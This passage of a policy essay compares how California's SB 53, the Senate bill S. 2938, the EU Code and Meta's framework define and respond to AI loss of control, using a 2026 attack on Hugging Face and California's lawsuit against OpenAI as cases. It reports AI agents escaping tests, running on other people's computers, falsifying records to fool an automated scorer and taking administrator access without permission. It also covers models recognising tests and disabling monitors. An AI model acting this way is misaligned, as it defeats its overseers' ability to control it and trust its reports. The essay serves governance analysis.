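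As passed in 2025, the Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

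Under these rules, a developer might not have to report an agent that ran on other people's computers for a month, but would have to report one that lost control of a robot and broke someone's finger. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No one is known to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception came closest to covering the attack, because the agents falsified records. But they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it would be hard to prove that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

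State senator Scott Wiener wrote the Act after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Wiener now thinks the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which can turn a company's own promises into legal duties. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control but had not done so. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that this failure to publish may have broken the law.

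*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53's high threshold for reporting incidents works against gathering evidence, because incidents in which nobody gets hurt are the least harmful way to learn what might go wrong.

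### Seven ways to lose control in a Senate bill

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines both loss of control and superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any one of the following:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
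2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
3. changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorisation
4. operates beyond the scope that people intended
5. pursues goals that people did not intend
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the seventh condition mentions harm. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot never to offer discounts, and the chatbot gives a customer 10% off. This meets the first two conditions, so it counts as a loss-of-control scenario even though the manager can switch the chatbot off at any time. The sixth condition is the closest to uncontrollable AI, but a system could meet it by getting past one safeguard while several others still worked.

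The definition of superintelligence is much narrower. A system must meet all three of these conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed" human mental performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly let it escape human control, creating grave new dangers for humanity.

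The second condition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, since a system only has to match people to meet it. With the third condition, the definition roughly describes an autonomous AGI that might rewrite itself to escape control. A system far more intelligent than any person would not qualify if it could not modify itself.

It makes a big difference that one definition requires any of its conditions and the other requires all of them. If a system had a 30% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, then

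$P(\text{any of seven}) = 1 - 0.7^7 \approx 92\%$

$P(\text{all of three}) = 0.3^3 = 2.7\%$

The seven conditions overlap, so the real difference would be smaller. For example, a system that deviates from its operators' rules usually also acts against its instructions.

The bill's main duties would apply to developers of any AI system that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, whether or not the system meets either definition. These developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the two definitions to decide what to test for and what to tell Congress.

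The broad first definition therefore wouldn't make the shop manager a criminal, but it could make the test results less useful. The programme is supposed to collect data on how likely each system is to cause various kinds of incident, including loss-of-control scenarios. A model that breaks an instruction once in 10,000 conversations will almost certainly break one at least once in a million conversations. Every popular model would score close to 100%, whether its failures involved giving away discounts or disabling its monitors. Officials could avoid this by reporting separately on each of the seven conditions.

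MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill but says it should require developers to disclose information before they train a system or use it internally. The ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, and OpenAI never released the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. The bill may reach slightly further, because it covers any developer that takes steps to start a training run. Officials could then request information about an unreleased model, but only if they knew it existed.

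### The three texts applied to the five test systems

The table assumes that training the escaped agents and the two superintelligences took enough computation to pass the legal thresholds.

| System | EU Code | SB 53 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | No. It is not AI | No | No |
| Grid controller | No. It is not general-purpose | No. It is not general-purpose | Only if its training passed the threshold |
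| Escaped agents | Yes. The developer must assess the risk beforehand and report a serious breach within five days | Yes, but the developer may not have to report an escape that hurts nobody | Yes. The escape is a loss-of-control scenario, but the bill doesn't require incident reports |
| Obedient superintelligence | Yes. The other three risks matter more than loss of control | Yes, mainly because it could help to make weapons | Yes. It may also meet the bill's definition of superintelligence |
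| Resistant superintelligence | Yes, but assessment helps only if it reveals the danger in time | Yes, with the same limitation | Yes, but the ban on release may come too late |

All three texts cover the escaped agents, which most definitions in the proposed superintelligence bans leave out. They do less about the obedient superintelligence. SB 53's rule on cyberattacks applies only to those carried out without meaningful human oversight, so it wouldn't cover an attack that the owner personally supervised. Rules for general-purpose models would also miss the grid controller if it were narrow, even though its operators could still depend on it dangerously.

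### What AI companies promise

Some companies have written loss of control into their safety policies. Google DeepMind's policy discusses misaligned models that could undermine human control, according to Chin and colleagues. They report that xAI divides AI risk into malicious use and loss of control, and measures tendencies that might worsen loss of control, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

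Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or switch off an AI system that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The definition doesn't mention superintelligence, although Meta aims to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone". Meta's definition is stricter than the EU's, which doesn't require the loss to be lasting.

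Meta watches for the loss of two abilities that people need to keep control, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. The first is judging whether a system is safe before releasing it. Meta could lose this ability if AI research moved faster than its testing, or if models behaved differently in tests than in real use. The second is monitoring a system while it runs, which Meta could lose if a model disabled its monitors or learned to behave in ways they didn't detect.

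If releasing a model could substantially contribute to one of these failures, Meta classes the risk as "high" and promises not to release the model until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. If continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to one, Meta classes the risk as "critical" and promises to continue only if the risk of catastrophe is "within acceptable levels". These commitments can apply earlier than SB 53's reporting rules because they cover a model that could disable its monitors, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

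A drawback is that Meta decides whether it has met its own standard. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that outside testers at Apollo Research found the Muse Spark model more likely to recognise tests than any other model they had seen. The framework lists this ability among those that could contribute to a loss of control. Meta found evidence that it had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model, and Meta released it. That may have been reasonable, but the framework gives no outsider the power to overrule such a decision.

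### Emergency plans

Precautions sometimes fail, so governments also need to plan what to do when people lose control of a system. RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness considers how to detect an incident, alert the right people and contain the system. It recommends that governments and developers agree on warning signs and responsibilities beforehand, because they may have little time to do so during an emergency.

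In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to a test involving AI agents but let the test continue. If a rule had required them to stop the test whenever an agent gained administrator access without permission, they would not have had to decide whether to continue.

A plan like this doesn't depend on how intelligent the agents are, but it needs a threshold for declaring an emergency. If every broken instruction set one off, as the definition in S. 2938 might suggest, staff would soon ignore the alarms. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out, combined with constant monitoring and technical limits on what AI systems can do. They think society may have to maintain these precautions indefinitely.

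### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also respond to a loss of control with laws that aren't specific to AI. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which lets the state stop activities, such as polluting a river, that interfere with rights the public shares.

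Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

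OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing for every violation of the business practices law. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. A million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, which could matter more than the money.

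The state can use public nuisance law against an incident that SB 53 didn't cover, because nuisance law doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But judges would have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard without a detailed standard, and the case could take years. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI had promised. If that claim succeeds, other companies may promise less, although SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

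### Four kinds of trigger

Each of these rules needs a trigger, which is a fact that brings a duty into effect. The main triggers differ in how early people can check them and in what each one fails to cover.

| Trigger | Examples | When people can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU threshold of $10^{25}$ operations; SB 53 and S. 2938 at $10^{26}$ | Before and during training | Says little about what a model can do |
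| Measured ability | EU risk tiers; Meta's risk thresholds | Once there is a model to test | Tests may miss an ability, or the model may hide it |
| Observed behaviour | SB 53's incident reports; California's lawsuit | After something has gone wrong | May come too late |
| Deployment setting | Stix and colleagues' proposed limits on access and permissions | Before each new use | An AI may escape its setting |

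Compute thresholds are easy to apply but can become outdated within a few years. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon pass the threshold, many of them no longer among the most advanced. A fixed threshold, like Aguirre's proposed caps, can also become too high as training becomes more efficient. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

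Measured ability is more closely related to the danger, and it is the only one of the four triggers that could distinguish a powerful hacking model from an equally expensive one that writes poetry. But the Muse Spark results show that tests may become less reliable as models get better at recognising them.

The deployment setting is the only trigger that would work well for the grid controller. The EU's AI Act already has separate rules based on setting, which class AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk and require that people be able to oversee and stop it. Stix and colleagues would also treat AI research as a high-stakes setting. That would have covered the tests at OpenAI, where the agents had access to the company's own research systems.

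A regulator could combine these triggers, using compute to decide which models to test, the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs, and the setting where it is used to decide how to limit its permissions. Reports of actual behaviour would then show where the earlier judgements had been wrong.

### Whether rules about behaviour act too late

The main objection to triggers based on behaviour is that some losses of control are permanent. A rule that applies only after an AI has evaded its developer won't help if nobody can regain control of it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence therefore want legal restrictions to depend on what a system could do.

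The objection applies less to the EU Code, which concerns loss of control but requires developers to assess the risk before release. It is strongest against SB 53's reporting rules and the lawsuit. How strong it is depends on how many recoverable incidents are likely to happen before a permanent one. If each escape has a chance $r$ of being permanent, independently of the others, the probability that at least $k$ recoverable escapes come first is

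$P = (1 - r)^k$

If 1% of escapes are permanent, there is an 82% chance that at least 20 recoverable escapes will happen before a permanent one, giving regulators many cases to learn from. If half are permanent, there is only a 50% chance of even one recoverable escape first. The first case resembles what happened with the agents of 2026, which people stopped within days. The second is closer to MIRI's account of superintelligence, in which a system hides its intentions until it is almost certain to win.

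Defenders of behavioural rules can reply that a superintelligence test would have missed every known incident, including the attack on Hugging Face. Rules about behaviour can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI had not expected its agents to organise themselves through an internal system.

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly discussing different systems. Escaped agents are likely to show warning signs that can trigger a behavioural rule. A resistant superintelligence may not, so it has to be stopped before anyone builds or runs it.

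Behavioural rules can also apply earlier if they don't require harm. The EU Code requires companies to take account of near misses, and S. 2938 counts attempts as incidents. California could require developers to report every escape from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt. If the lawsuit's figures are right, OpenAI would have had to file at most a few dozen more reports than the number of incidents it made public, and a state office could easily read them all.
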